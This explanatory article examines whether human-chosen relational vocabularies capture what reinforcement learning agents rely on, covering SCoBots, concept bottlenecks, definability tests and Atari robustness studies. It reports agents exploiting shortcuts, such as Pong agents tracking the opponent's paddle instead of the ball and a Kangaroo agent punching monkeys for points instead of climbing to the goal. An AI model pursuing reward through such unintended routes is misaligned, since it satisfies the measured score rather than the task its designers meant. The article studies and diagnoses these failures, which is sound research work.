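# Can relations chosen by people describe what reinforcement learning agents rely on?

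## What it means for a vocabulary to capture what an agent uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many attempts the agent adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to collect more reward in the long run. Modern agents usually store the policy in a neural network, which contains many adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell why the agent chose a particular action by reading those numbers.

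Some researchers build agents that must base their decisions on a list of properties and relations that people chose beforehand, such as how far the player is from the ball, whether one block sits on another, or whether the ladder is to the left. This list is the agent's vocabulary. It lets people follow the agent's decisions, but it may lack a relation the agent needs, or one that a freely trained agent would have used. People can also use a vocabulary to describe an agent that learned without one.

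### From pixels to named relations

A vocabulary of relations needs objects to relate. An object-centric state provides them by describing a scene as a list of objects with their properties instead of as pixels. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) uses this kind of state for Taxi, a small grid world in which a taxi fetches a passenger and drives to a destination. The list for the five-by-five grid contains one taxi, one passenger, one destination and 26 walls, each with a position. The paper defines five relations over these objects, each a true-or-false function of two objects' properties. One of them, touch_N(taxi, wall), is true when a wall lies exactly one cell north of the taxi. The action North increases the taxi's y coordinate by one unless this relation is true, in which case the taxi stays where it is.

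Logicians call this kind of named, true-or-false property or relation a predicate. Relational reinforcement learning has used hand-written predicates since about 2001. *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Luo, 2019) uses two predicates to describe four blocks and a floor to its agent. The predicate on(X, Y) is true when block X rests on Y, and top(X) is true when X is the highest block in its column. Every predicate also needs a grounding, a rule that determines the states in which it is true. The grounding for touch_N is one line of arithmetic on coordinates.

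Other vocabularies consist mostly of numbers. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built SCoBots, agents that play Atari video games. An object detector turns the screen into a list of objects. Relational functions, which are fixed formulas for quantities such as horizontal distance or speed, compute numbers from the objects' properties, and an action selector maps those numbers to a joystick move. They trained the selector as a small neural network, then converted it into a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no threshold tests that a person can trace. In one state of the game Skiing, the tree selected RIGHT because the signed horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

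The numbers in the middle form a concept bottleneck, a layer of quantities named by people. The decision is meant to depend on the input "solely through the predicted concepts" (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025). The design comes from image classification, where a network might have to identify a bird's species from quantities such as "black wings" and "medium sized".

### Relations that follow from other relations

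A short list of functions can express relations that are not on the list. For example, the horizontal directed distance from the player to a ladder is D_x = x_ladder − x_player. When D_x is positive, the ladder is on the right and left_of(player, ladder) is true; when it is negative, the ladder is on the left. A vocabulary with directed distances therefore needs no separate entry for "left of", and the vertical distance D_y gives "above" and "below" in the same way. The straight-line (Euclidean) distance can also be computed from them, as the square root of D_x² + D_y². An agent given only straight-line distances cannot recover the ordering, because a ladder five pixels to the left and one five pixels to the right are equally far away.

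Contact takes a little more. Programmers usually treat objects as upright boxes, and Mozilla's *3D collision detection* gives the standard check: two boxes intersect when their ranges overlap on every axis. A box with center x₁ and width w₁ covers the range from x₁ − w₁/2 to x₁ + w₁/2. Two such ranges overlap exactly when their centers lie closer together than the two half-widths combined. With heights h₁ and h₂ treated likewise, two objects on a flat screen overlap when

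$$|D_x| < \frac{w_1 + w_2}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad |D_y| < \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2}.$$

(Replace < by ≤ if boxes whose edges merely meet should count as touching.)

Whether two objects touch depends on their sizes as well as the distance between them. For example, two objects at the same height with centers 10 pixels apart overlap if they are 8 and 16 pixels wide, because the threshold is half their combined width, or 12 pixels. If both are 8 pixels wide, the threshold is 8 and a gap of two pixels separates them. The distances are identical in the two scenes, so no formula that uses only distances can determine whether objects touch.

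Delfosse and colleagues list height and width among the object properties in their main text, but the table of properties in their appendix leaves both out. In many games the omission would do little harm. Pong's paddle, for example, is always 16 pixels high, so a learner can account for that constant in the threshold it applies to the distance. The omission becomes a problem when objects of the same class differ in size, as long and short platforms do.

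What a vocabulary can express also depends on the permitted ways of combining its entries. A block is on top of its column if no other block is on it, so anyone who knows all the "on" facts can work out the "top" facts. Jiang and Luo still had to supply "top" separately because their rule language has no negation. Logicians have mapped such limits for much richer languages. Below, a feature is definable if its value can be worked out from the vocabulary values using the permitted ways of combining them.

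### Four questions behind one word

The claim that a vocabulary captures an agent's behavior may mean that *some policy that uses only the vocabulary scores as well* as an unrestricted one. Scores are the most common evidence. Delfosse and colleagues report that SCoBots did at least as well as agents trained on pixels in all nine Atari games tested, and slightly better in five. But people had pruned the SCoBots' inputs and, in some games, added rewards, so the vocabulary was not the only difference. A score comparison also doesn't show whether the pixel agent used anything like a distance, because it compares two separate agents.

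Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, call a variable "policy irrelevant" if some optimal policy ignores it. In Taxi, the passenger's destination is irrelevant until the passenger is on board. This definition concerns possible policies, so a particular trained agent may still vary its route with the destination before then, wherever two routes are equally good. They also repeat a warning from the computer scientist Andrew McCallum that an agent may need more distinctions to learn the best policy than to express it. In their toy example, merging two states hides that one is worth more than the other. The agent then settles on the action with the larger immediate reward, because both actions now appear to lead to the same place.

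A different claim is that *this agent's choices are definable from the vocabulary*. This claim is about one trained agent, good or bad, and it is true if the values of the vocabulary's relations determine what that agent does.

Even when object properties contain the information an agent needs, a readable action selector may be unable to use it. A neural network that receives two x coordinates can subtract one from the other. A decision tree that compares one number with one threshold at a time has to approximate the subtraction with many splits. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relational functions but kept the object properties, the change significantly affected their neural selectors in one of nine games and hurt the decision trees in six.

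Finally, the claim may be that *the agent in fact depends on the named relation*. Testing this requires changing the relation and observing how the agent acts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats such interventions as an operational test of whether a model uses its concepts. The tester overwrites a concept's value and checks whether the output changes as an expert would expect. Changing the environment can also test dependence. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible in Pong, agents that had mastered the game fell to the level of random play.

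### The equal-values test

Definability has the cleanest test. Take two states in which every vocabulary value is the same. If the agent acts differently in them, something outside the vocabulary made the difference, and no formula, tree or network over the vocabulary can reproduce both choices. Write g(s) for the vocabulary values in state s and π(s) for the agent's action there. The vocabulary passes if, for every pair of states,

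$$\pi(s) \neq \pi(s') \;\Rightarrow\; g(s) \neq g(s').$$

For an agent that picks actions at random with certain probabilities, the test uses those probabilities in place of the action. Passing the test shows that some function from vocabulary to action exists, but not whether a given language can express it. For example, "top" passes relative to "on", although Jiang and Luo's rules could not express it.

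*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) states this condition for an optimal policy and uses it to choose concepts from a large bank. The paper adds a stricter condition, that two states must have different vocabulary values whenever any action's expected future reward differs between them. The stricter condition leads to a guarantee about scores. If states with equal vocabulary values never differ by more than ε in the expected future reward of any action, the best policy over the vocabulary scores at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² below the optimum. Here γ is the discount factor, a number below one that makes later rewards count for less.

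The guarantee is loose. At γ = 0.99, the value used in the SCoBots experiments, the multiplier on ε is 20,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the total discounted reward is at most 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below 0.005.

Few vocabularies pass the equal-values test outright. Espinosa Zarlenga calls incompleteness the typical case in real annotated datasets, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a later task will need. A graded form is therefore more useful. Sort the states into groups with equal vocabulary values c, find the agent's most likely action a in each group, and average the probability of that action over the groups, weighted by how often each occurs:

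$$M = \sum_c P(c)\, \max_a P(a \mid c).$$

M is the highest rate at which any rule over the vocabulary can match the agent. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses the same idea in its "completeness score" for classifiers. The score is the best accuracy obtainable from the concept values alone, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and the full model scores 1. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) reasons that if the concepts are not enough to recover the output, the model is probably using information that they leave out.

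A companion measure from information theory is the uncertainty about the agent's action that remains once the vocabulary values are known. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Espinosa Zarlenga defines concepts as complete when the input adds close to zero information about the label beyond what the concepts provide. With the agent's action as the label, this added information equals the remaining uncertainty if the agent never randomizes. Otherwise, it equals the remaining uncertainty minus the part due to the agent's own randomness, which no vocabulary could predict.

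### A wall in the way

Consider an agent in a maze whose goal is to the right. The agent goes right unless a wall blocks the next cell, in which case it goes up. The vocabulary contains only the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. Suppose a wall blocks the next cell in 30% of the states with any given pair of distances.

Two states with the same distances, one with the wall and one without, now have equal vocabulary values and different actions, so the vocabulary fails the test. The best rule over distances is "always go right", which matches the agent in 70% of states. The remaining uncertainty is

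$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits},$$

out of at most one bit for two actions. More training data, a larger network or finer measurement of the distances would change neither figure. Adding the predicate "path clear", true when no wall stands directly to the right, splits every group in two. The agent always goes right in one half and always goes up in the other, so the match rate rises to 100% and the uncertainty drops to zero. If walls occurred at only half of the distance pairs, weighted by frequency, the original vocabulary would have reached 85% with 0.44 bits left over.

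Designers do write such predicates. In Taxi, the relation touch_E(taxi, wall) is the negation of "path clear". For the grid world MiniGrid, Raman and colleagues used 44 yes-or-no concepts derived from 12 features. Four of those features mark an obstacle to the right of, to the left of, below or above the agent.

A person could reach a match rate of 70% here by answering "right" every time, without any vocabulary. The rescaling by Yeh and colleagues would give the distances a score of 0.4, because it compares them with a 50/50 guess between two actions, even though they do no better than always guessing the most common action.

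The match rate also does not determine reward. In a grid where a blocked move has no effect, as in Taxi, "always go right" stops at the first wall and never reaches the goal, despite its 70% match rate. The opposite also happens. Raman and colleagues give an example with four numbered states in a ring, where only the odd-numbered states give a reward. A policy that uses whether the number is even earns 9.5. A policy that uses only whether the number is divisible by three still earns 9.1, even though it cannot distinguish state 1, which gives a reward, from state 2, which does not.

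The number of entries missing from a vocabulary is also a poor guide to how well it captures what an agent uses. Yeh and colleagues construct a model whose output depends on whether an odd or even number of independent yes-or-no concepts are true. If a single concept is missing, the rest predict the output no better than chance, however many there are.

### What equal values can hide

The test is hard to apply to a recorded agent. Pixel distances among several objects can combine in so many ways that two recorded states seldom match on all of them, and a vocabulary can then pass simply because there are no pairs to compare. The usual remedy is to train a predictor of the output from the vocabulary values and measure its accuracy on new cases. Yeh and colleagues use a small two-layer network. Apart from sampling error, the predictor's accuracy is a lower estimate of M, so a low figure may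 reflect a weak predictor. If the agent does not randomize, a single pair of states with equal values and different actions is enough to show that the vocabulary fails the test.

Errors in measuring concepts can lower an agent's score about as much as missing concepts, which can make the two problems hard to tell apart. Raman and colleagues tested this in CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The agent scored 77 on a 100-point scale with a vocabulary of three concepts and concept detectors that were 95% accurate. It scored 38 with a vocabulary of two concepts, and 43 with detectors that were 85% accurate.

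Raw coordinates cause a subtler problem. In one fixed maze, the agent's x and y determine whether a wall stands to its right, so "path clear" is definable from position and a vocabulary of coordinates passes the test. But the resulting rule is a lookup table for that maze. If the walls move, the same coordinates go with different actions. Diuk and colleagues represented walls as objects for this reason. A touch relation treats every wall alike, wherever it stands, instead of tying a wall's effect to particular cells as a description by location does. Definability therefore holds relative to a set of states, and a result from the training levels may not carry over to altered ones.

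The same problem arises when two quantities always change together. Jong and Stone point out that if a relevant variable is duplicated, each copy becomes irrelevant given the other, although the pair remains relevant. Suppose the vocabulary contains one copy and the agent relies on the other. The agent's choices can then be defined perfectly from the vocabulary, and a decision tree fitted to them would predict every choice correctly while using the wrong variable. Changing one copy while holding the other fixed is the only way to tell which one the agent uses.

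## Pong: agents that followed the opponent instead of the ball

In the video game Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down one side of the screen to hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The computer-controlled opponent keeps its paddle almost level with the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues found that one of their SCoBots relied on the opponent's paddle. The agent's scores didn't reveal this because the two heights rarely differ by much in the ordinary game.

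### From screen to joystick

SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) have two bottlenecks, first a list of objects and then a list of relations.

An object extractor produces the first list from the most recent frames. It gives each object's class (such as "ball"), current and previous position, orientation and color. In the main experiments, a program called OCAtari read the objects from the game's memory almost without error, so the agents didn't have to learn to detect objects in images. Delfosse and colleagues also simulated a worse extractor, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by random amounts with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Agents with neural action selectors learned about as well with these errors as without them in every game except Kangaroo.

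The second component applies the relational functions. The appendix of the paper lists eight:

| Function | Applies to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | two objects | horizontal and vertical distance, D_x and D_y |
| Euclidean distance | two objects | straight-line distance |
| Trajectory | two objects | the point where one object projects at a right angle onto the other's path |
| Center | two objects | midpoint of the shortest line between them |
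| Speed | one object | pixels moved per step |
| Velocity | one object | movement per step, with its direction |
| Color | one object | a color name, such as red |
| Top k | several objects | only the k objects closest to the player |

The last entry is more a filter than a relation. The main text gives a slightly different list, which includes a "plan intersection" that seems to be another name for the trajectory function. Designers can also pass object properties through unchanged, so the action selector receives raw positions as well as relations. In Pong, the two paddles and the ball form three pairs, which already yield six directed distances.

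If ω is the extractor, μ the step that applies the functions and ρ the action selector, the whole policy is

$$\pi(s) = \rho(\mu(\omega(s))).$$

The neural network first used as ρ has two hidden layers of 64 units. Delfosse and colleagues trained it for 20 million frames with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent plays with its current policy, and PPO estimates which actions turned out better than expected and makes them more likely. PPO also limits how much each update can change the policy.

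They then converted the network into a decision tree with VIPER, an algorithm that Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018. VIPER records the network's choices and fits a tree to them. It then lets the tree play, records what the network would do in each state the tree reaches, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. Without these rounds, the tree would have no examples of the situations that its own mistakes lead to. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm.

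The finished tree plays the game itself, so its thresholds are the actual steps of its decisions, whereas most explanations of neural networks are separate calculations made afterwards. But the tree imitates a network, and its thresholds are only an approximate guide to that network.

### The wrong paddle

The Pong discovery came from an agent with an unpruned vocabulary. Delfosse and colleagues traced the tree's decision in one game state and found that it rested on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent seemed to be largely ignoring the ball. (One path through a tree covers only the states that follow that path, so this was a reason for suspicion more than a finding about the whole policy.)

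They then noticed that the game makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay. To measure how closely, they let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation was 99.6%, where 100% would mean that one height is an exact straight-line function of the other. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, which compare only rank order, were 99.5% and 96.4%.

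A rough calculation shows that this is close enough to play by. If someone predicts the ball's height from the opponent's with a straight line, the typical error is

$$\sqrt{1-0.996^2} \approx 0.09$$

times the standard deviation of the ball's height. The player's paddle can move over a range of 156 pixels. If the ball's height is spread evenly over the same range, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels, and the typical error is about 4. The 16-pixel paddle reaches 8 pixels to either side of its center, so an agent that goes by the opponent would still return most balls.

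Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. It predicts success in training but stops doing so when the task changes slightly. A known example is in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, trained agents still headed for the end of the level.

Delfosse and colleagues also attribute the shortcut in Pong to the ball flickering on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide. This is plausible for an agent that learns from pixels, but less convincing for the SCoBots, because OCAtari reads positions from memory rather than from the drawn image, where the flicker occurs.

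The vocabulary contained every relation the agent needed, including the one a person would name first, the vertical distance from the player to the ball. The agent could also use the distance to the opponent. The two distances led to almost the same moves, so relying on the ball would have earned the agent little extra reward.

### Hiding, freezing and removing the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues tested whether the agents depended on the opponent by using two altered versions of the game. In *NoEnemy*, the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. In *LazyEnemy*, it stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, so it stands still while the agent has to position its paddle.

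In ordinary Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the unpruned SCoBots averaged 17.2 and pixel-based PPO agents 16.4. Humans score 14.6 and random play −20.7. With the opponent hidden, both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play, as did pixel-based agents trained with DQN, an older algorithm.

Freezing the opponent is the more telling change, because every object remains in view. A larger 2025 study by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, includes this test for six kinds of pixel-based agent. Five of them scored between 5 and 20 in ordinary Pong and between −18 and −13 against the frozen opponent. The PPO agent, for example, fell from 18 to −15. IMPALA, an agent trained on many copies of the game at once, fell only from 9 to 6. It ran in a different software setup from the rest, so the comparison is imperfect,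 but the result suggests that agents trained on Pong do not always rely this heavily on the opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the SCoBots simply by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agents could play both ordinary Pong and *NoEnemy*. They didn't know where the opponent was, but they won points by returning the ball at steep angles, which made it hard for the opponent to reach.

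An agent whose vocabulary leaves out the opponent receives the same kind of input whether or not the opponent is visible, so its success in *NoEnemy* is unsurprising. Its score in the ordinary game is more informative. It scored 17.5, against 17.2 before the repair, so it could play as well without the opponent's position. However, Delfosse and colleagues had also pruned colors, straight-line distances and several other entries, so the two agents differ in more than whether they use the opponent's position.

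Another remedy leaves the vocabulary unchanged and gives the agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle near the height of the ball. This reward was meant to speed up learning, since a beginner playing at random needs about 2,200 steps to score a point, and with the extra reward it needed about 820. But agents trained this way also did not rely on the opponent. So when two relations are available, which one an agent uses depends on the reward as well as the vocabulary.

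### Why importance maps looked reassuring

People had inspected pixel-based Pong agents before, usually with importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's output. For PPO and DQN agents, the maps highlighted the player's paddle, the ball and the opponent. That looks like sensible play, with the agent tracking the ball and watching the opponent to aim past it.

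An agent that uses the opponent as a stand-in for the ball can produce the same map. The map shows how important each region is, but not what the agent computes from it, so a high value on the opponent's paddle could mean that the agent is aiming away from the paddle or moving to its height. The maps also come from ordinary play, where the ball and the opponent are nearly always level, so following either one leads to the same move.

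Delfosse and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on the faithfulness of such maps and on their granularity, meaning how fine a distinction they can make. The evidence is stronger for the doubt about granularity, because the maps marked the opponent as important and the agents did depend on it. People made the mistake when they explained why those regions were highlighted. A tree over named relations makes that mistake less likely, because it specifies "vertical distance from player to opponent" and not just "opponent".

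### Seventeen games with small changes

The Pong result could have been an isolated case. In their 2025 study, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games and 32 variants, with one to four variants per game. The variants came from HackAtari, a toolkit introduced in *HackAtari* (2024) with 50 variations on 16 Atari games. Most variants make the game easier or change something that should not matter, such as a color, so an agent that has learned the intended task should do at least as well as before.

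All agents trained on the original games only. Each then played 30 episodes of every version without further training. More than 120 people also took part, on one variant in each of 15 games. The study expresses the results as performance change. If M is the agent's score and R the score of random play, in the original or the modified game, then

$$PC = \frac{(M_{mod} - R_{mod}) - (M_{orig} - R_{orig})}{|M_{orig} - R_{orig}|}.$$

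A value of 0 means no change, and −100% means the agent has dropped to random play. For the PPO agent in Pong, a fall in score from 18 to −15 gives about −85%, assuming random play also scores −20.7 against the frozen opponent.

The human players' scores did not drop systematically, as the agents' did. In Boxing, the scores of all six pixel-based agents fell from between 77 and 99 to between −7 and −1 when the player's character was turned red. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, stopping all the cars at the edge lowered one DQN variant's score from 33 to 0 but raised the PPO agent's from 31 to 39. These two agents had scored about the same in the original game, so they must have done so in different ways.

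The study also tested object-centric agents, including SCoBots and a "semantic vector" agent, which receives the objects' positions, outlines and classes but no relations. Overall, SCoBots lost roughly 20% of their performance. That average covers very different cases:

| Change | Pixel-based PPO | Semantic vector | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
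| Bank Heist: two police cars | 1062 → 0 | 1163 → 61 | 720 → 108 |
| Fishing Derby: fish on different sides | 41 → −98 | 18 → 3 | 23 → −4 |
| Amidar: enemies become pigs | 1052 → 1313 | 357 → 25 | 116 → 18 |

Color changes barely affected the agents that work from lists of objects. This was almost guaranteed, because the semantic vector contains no colors and an extractor that reads the game's memory finds the ball whatever color the screen shows. A detector that works from the image might fail on a red ball and pass its error on to the agent.

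When the gameplay changed, however, SCoBots lost 85% of their score in Bank Heist, a game about robbing banks while evading the police. The vocabulary can still describe the new situation, because distances to police cars are as well defined as before, but the rule that the agent learned over those distances fails. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues likewise conclude that object-centric inputs mainly protect against visual changes and do not fully remove shortcuts when the game's dynamics change.

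The SCoBots' smaller losses should also be judged against their starting scores. In Breakout they kept all of their 21 points, but the pixel-based agent started with 391. An agent that plays a game poorly has less skill to lose, and the 20% figure does not account for that.

### What a drop in score can establish

When an agent's score falls after a change, something that changed mattered to it. Going from there to a particular feature takes more evidence.

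Suppose a Pong agent moves its paddle to a weighted average of the two heights it could follow:

$$h = w\,y_{opponent} + (1-w)\,y_{ball}.$$

In ordinary Pong the two heights nearly coincide, so h is about right for any w between 0 and 1, and the score is little help in estimating w. If the opponent freezes 40 pixels above or below the ball, the agent's paddle is off by 40w pixels. It misses if this error exceeds 8 pixels (ignoring the size of the ball), which happens whenever w is above 0.2. An agent that gives the ball three quarters of the weight is off by 10 pixels, so it loses the point just as an agent that ignores the ball does. A collapse in score against the frozen opponent therefore shows that the agent relies on the opponent to some extent, but not that it ignores the ball.

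For the same reason, equal drops in score are weak evidence that two agents use the same feature. SCoBots and pixel-based agents both fell to random play when the opponent disappeared, but random play scores close to the minimum, and agents can fall that far for different reasons. One agent might steer toward the opponent's height, another might work out the ball's path from where the opponent hit it, and a third might choose poor actions whenever a paddle is missing from the screen.

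The evidence that the SCoBots followed the opponent is stronger because the relation already appeared in their tree, so hiding the opponent tested a specific prediction, which held. The comparable evidence for the pixel-based agents was only an importance map and a fall in score. The frozen-opponent results make it likely that most of them use the opponent in some way, but finding out how requires other methods, such as probes that read information from inside the network.

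Unfamiliar inputs may instead explain many of the drops. In Amidar, for example, the pixel-based agent coped with the pigs, but the semantic vector agent did not. Another object-centric agent, which received a picture in which every object is the same white shape, hardly changed, going from 525 to 513. One that received a separate picture layer for each class of object fell from 527 to 108. The pigs probably counted as a new class, for which the layers and the vector had no place, so the enemies vanished from the agent's input. If so, the drop reflects a gap in how the designers encoded enemies and is weak evidence about the strategy the agent had learned.

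Freezing the Pong opponent keeps each object within its usual range of positions, which avoids the crudest form of this problem but not all of it. When two quantities have a correlation of 99.6% in training, any test that separates them must show the agent combinations it has rarely seen.

A score can also fall because there are fewer points to win. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive child, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys on the way earns more points. HackAtari's "no danger" variant removes the monkeys, and the PPO agent's score dropped from 13,525 to 0. The agent may have recognized every object correctly and scored nothing because the monkeys were gone. The formula for performance change subtracts the score of random play, but this doesn't correct for the lost points. The human players' scores are a useful comparison because they faced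 the same loss and could respond by climbing.

Better controls can rule out some of these explanations. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares how agents trained with different algorithms distribute their attention in Breakout and how well they withstand color changes. One change recolors the bricks, and another recolors the score display and the wall above the bricks, altering a similar number of pixels. If an agent's performance drops more under one change than the other, the amount of visual change is unlikely to be the reason.

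HackAtari can alter only what the game keeps in its memory, so many of its variants switch something off. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the games from scratch in *JAXtari*, which lets people make changes such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo instead of just deleting the monkeys. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games and tested them on modified versions. Most changes lowered performance and few improved it, so the pattern from the 2025 study extends to a wider range of modifications. They treat performance change as a proxy for whether an agent has learned the causes at work in a task or a brittle rule of thumb. Rebuilding the games does not remove the weaknesses of this proxy described above.

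Their software also allows a more precise experiment, because a program can overwrite single values in the game's state between two steps. Someone could move only the opponent's paddle at some moment in an ordinary game, then compare the agent's next move with the one it would have made otherwise. Repeating this with the ball, at many distances, would give an estimate of w for an agent that follows the formula above. Pixel-based agents usually receive the last four frames together, so the paddle would have to move in all four. Otherwise the agent would be reacting to a paddle that jumps.

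## Nine Atari games: what changes when explicit relations are removed

The Pong agent had the right relation available but used a different one. Delfosse and colleagues also tested whether agents need explicit relations at all by training SCoBots on nine Atari games with and without relational functions.

### Scores with the full vocabulary

For each game, three agents of each kind were trained from different random starting points. Each agent trained for 20 million frames, or about 93 hours of play at 60 frames per second. Its score was measured every 500,000 frames, and the best version's score was then averaged over 20 further episodes. Only the guided SCoBots had pruned vocabularies and, in some games, extra rewards, so the unguided SCoBots are the fairer comparison with agents trained on pixels.

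| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Pixel PPO, v5 | Pixel PPO, v4 | Random | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 51.4 | 23.1 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 | 52 | 3,035 |
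| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

(The labels v4 and v5 stand for an older and a newer version of the game environments. All SCoBots played v5.)

Within v5, the claim that SCoBots perform at least on par with pixel-based agents is fair, though three agents per game is a small sample. SCoBots scored slightly higher in five games (Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis), but in Seaquest and Tennis their lead is smaller than the spread of their own scores. In Skiing, the two kinds of agent were on par, but both did worse than random play. Their average and spread match to the last digit, so they probably settled into the same useless behavior.

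The v4 results are a bigger problem for the claim. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player, the unguided SCoBots scored 91 in Kangaroo, the v5 pixel agents 25 and the v4 pixel agents 444. In Asterix, the three scores were 59, 23 and 123. Delfosse and colleagues describe their v5 pixel agents as slightly worse overall than those in the original PPO paper. That description doesn't fit Kangaroo, where their agents scored 790 points and the original ones scored 9,929.

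In v5, the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of using its new choice, which makes precise play harder. The v4 agents also trained with reward clipping, which shrinks large rewards to a standard size and often steadies learning in games where rewards run into the hundreds. The v5 agents trained without it, to match the SCoBots. The v4 scores aren't a fair comparison either, since SCoBots might also have done better under those conditions, and in Bowling the pixel agents did worse in v4 than in v5. The table suggests that SCoBots perform about as well as pixel agents in this setup, but it doesn't show whether they could match pixel agents trained under conditions that suit pixel agents.

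### Why a network can do without the relations

Without explicit relations, neural selectors did noticeably worse in only one of the nine games, Seaquest, while decision trees did worse in six.

Removing the functions takes no information away, because every relation in the SCoBots' list is computed from object properties, which the selectors still received. The ablation therefore tests whether a selector can rebuild the relations it needs.

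For a neural network, rebuilding a directed distance is easy. Each unit in its first layer multiplies the inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up with a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. With weight 1 on the flag's x coordinate, weight −1 on the player's and a constant of −15, a unit computes

$$h = \max(0,\; x_{flag} - x_{player} - 15),$$

which is above zero exactly when the flag is more than 15 pixels to the right. One of the 64 units in the layer is enough.

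Other relations cost more. Straight-line distance involves squares and a root, so a network of such units can only approximate it with flat pieces. The trajectory function is harder still. If one object is at p and moves with velocity v, the projection of another object at q onto its path is

$$p + \frac{(q-p)\cdot v}{|v|^2}\,v,$$

which multiplies and divides inputs by each other. A small network can approximate this over the range of positions it sees in training, but it has to spend units and experience on doing so.

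### Why a decision tree needs someone to subtract first

A tree that receives the directed distance can express "more than 15 pixels to the right" with one test and two leaves, the endpoints where it makes a decision. The same condition is much harder to express with a tree that receives only the two x coordinates.

Let a be the player's x coordinate and b the flag's, both whole numbers from 0 to 159, the width of an Atari screen. The rule is then b − a ≥ 16. Since each test compares one coordinate with one number, every leaf covers a rectangle of (a, b) pairs. Now consider the pairs that only just satisfy the rule:

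$$(0,16),\ (1,17),\ (2,18),\ \dots,\ (143,159).$$

The 144 pairs of the form (a, a + 16) must all fall in different leaves. Each leaf is a rectangle, so a leaf containing both (10, 26) and (40, 56) would also contain (40, 26), where the flag is 14 pixels to the left. In general, if a is smaller than a′, a leaf that contains (a, a + 16) and (a′, a′ + 16) also contains (a′, a + 16). The distance there is 16 − (a′ − a), which is below 16, so the leaf gives a wrong answer. The tree therefore needs at least 144 leaves for the positive cases alone.

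The same argument applies to the 145 pairs that only just fail the rule, from (0, 15) to (144, 159), because any rectangle containing two of them has a corner that satisfies the rule. An exact tree therefore needs at least 289 leaves, and 289 are enough if it first determines the value of a and then tests b once.

A useful tree doesn't have to be exact. Suppose it divides the first 144 values of a into eight strips of 18 and uses one threshold on b in each, with a single leaf for the remaining values. If all pairs of positions are equally common, this tree of 17 leaves is correct in 97.5% of cases. But the errors all fall near the boundary. The tree should begin to count the flag as far to the right at 16 pixels, but it does so at anything from 8 to 25, depending on where the skier stands within a strip, which makes it poor for steering between two flags. A policy that uses several distances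 also needs a set of thresholds like this for each of them, often repeated in different branches.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found the same weakness in practice. They fitted trees to neural agents on eight Atari games, seven of which are in the table above. Trees that tested single coordinates didn't come close to the networks' scores, even with many nodes. When the trees could also test the difference between any two inputs, trees with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks in six games and had comparable scores in the other two. A tree with 64 nodes has at most 32 leaves, far too few to express even one exact distance test in raw coordinates.

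A program generated the relations for these trees by subtracting every input from every other, so nobody had to choose them. These differences include velocities, because an object's position minus its previous position is its movement. Seaquest has 172 inputs and therefore 14,706 distinct differences, and the fitting program ran out of memory on games of this size. After Kohler and colleagues dropped inputs that never change, Seaquest had 54 inputs and 1,431 differences.

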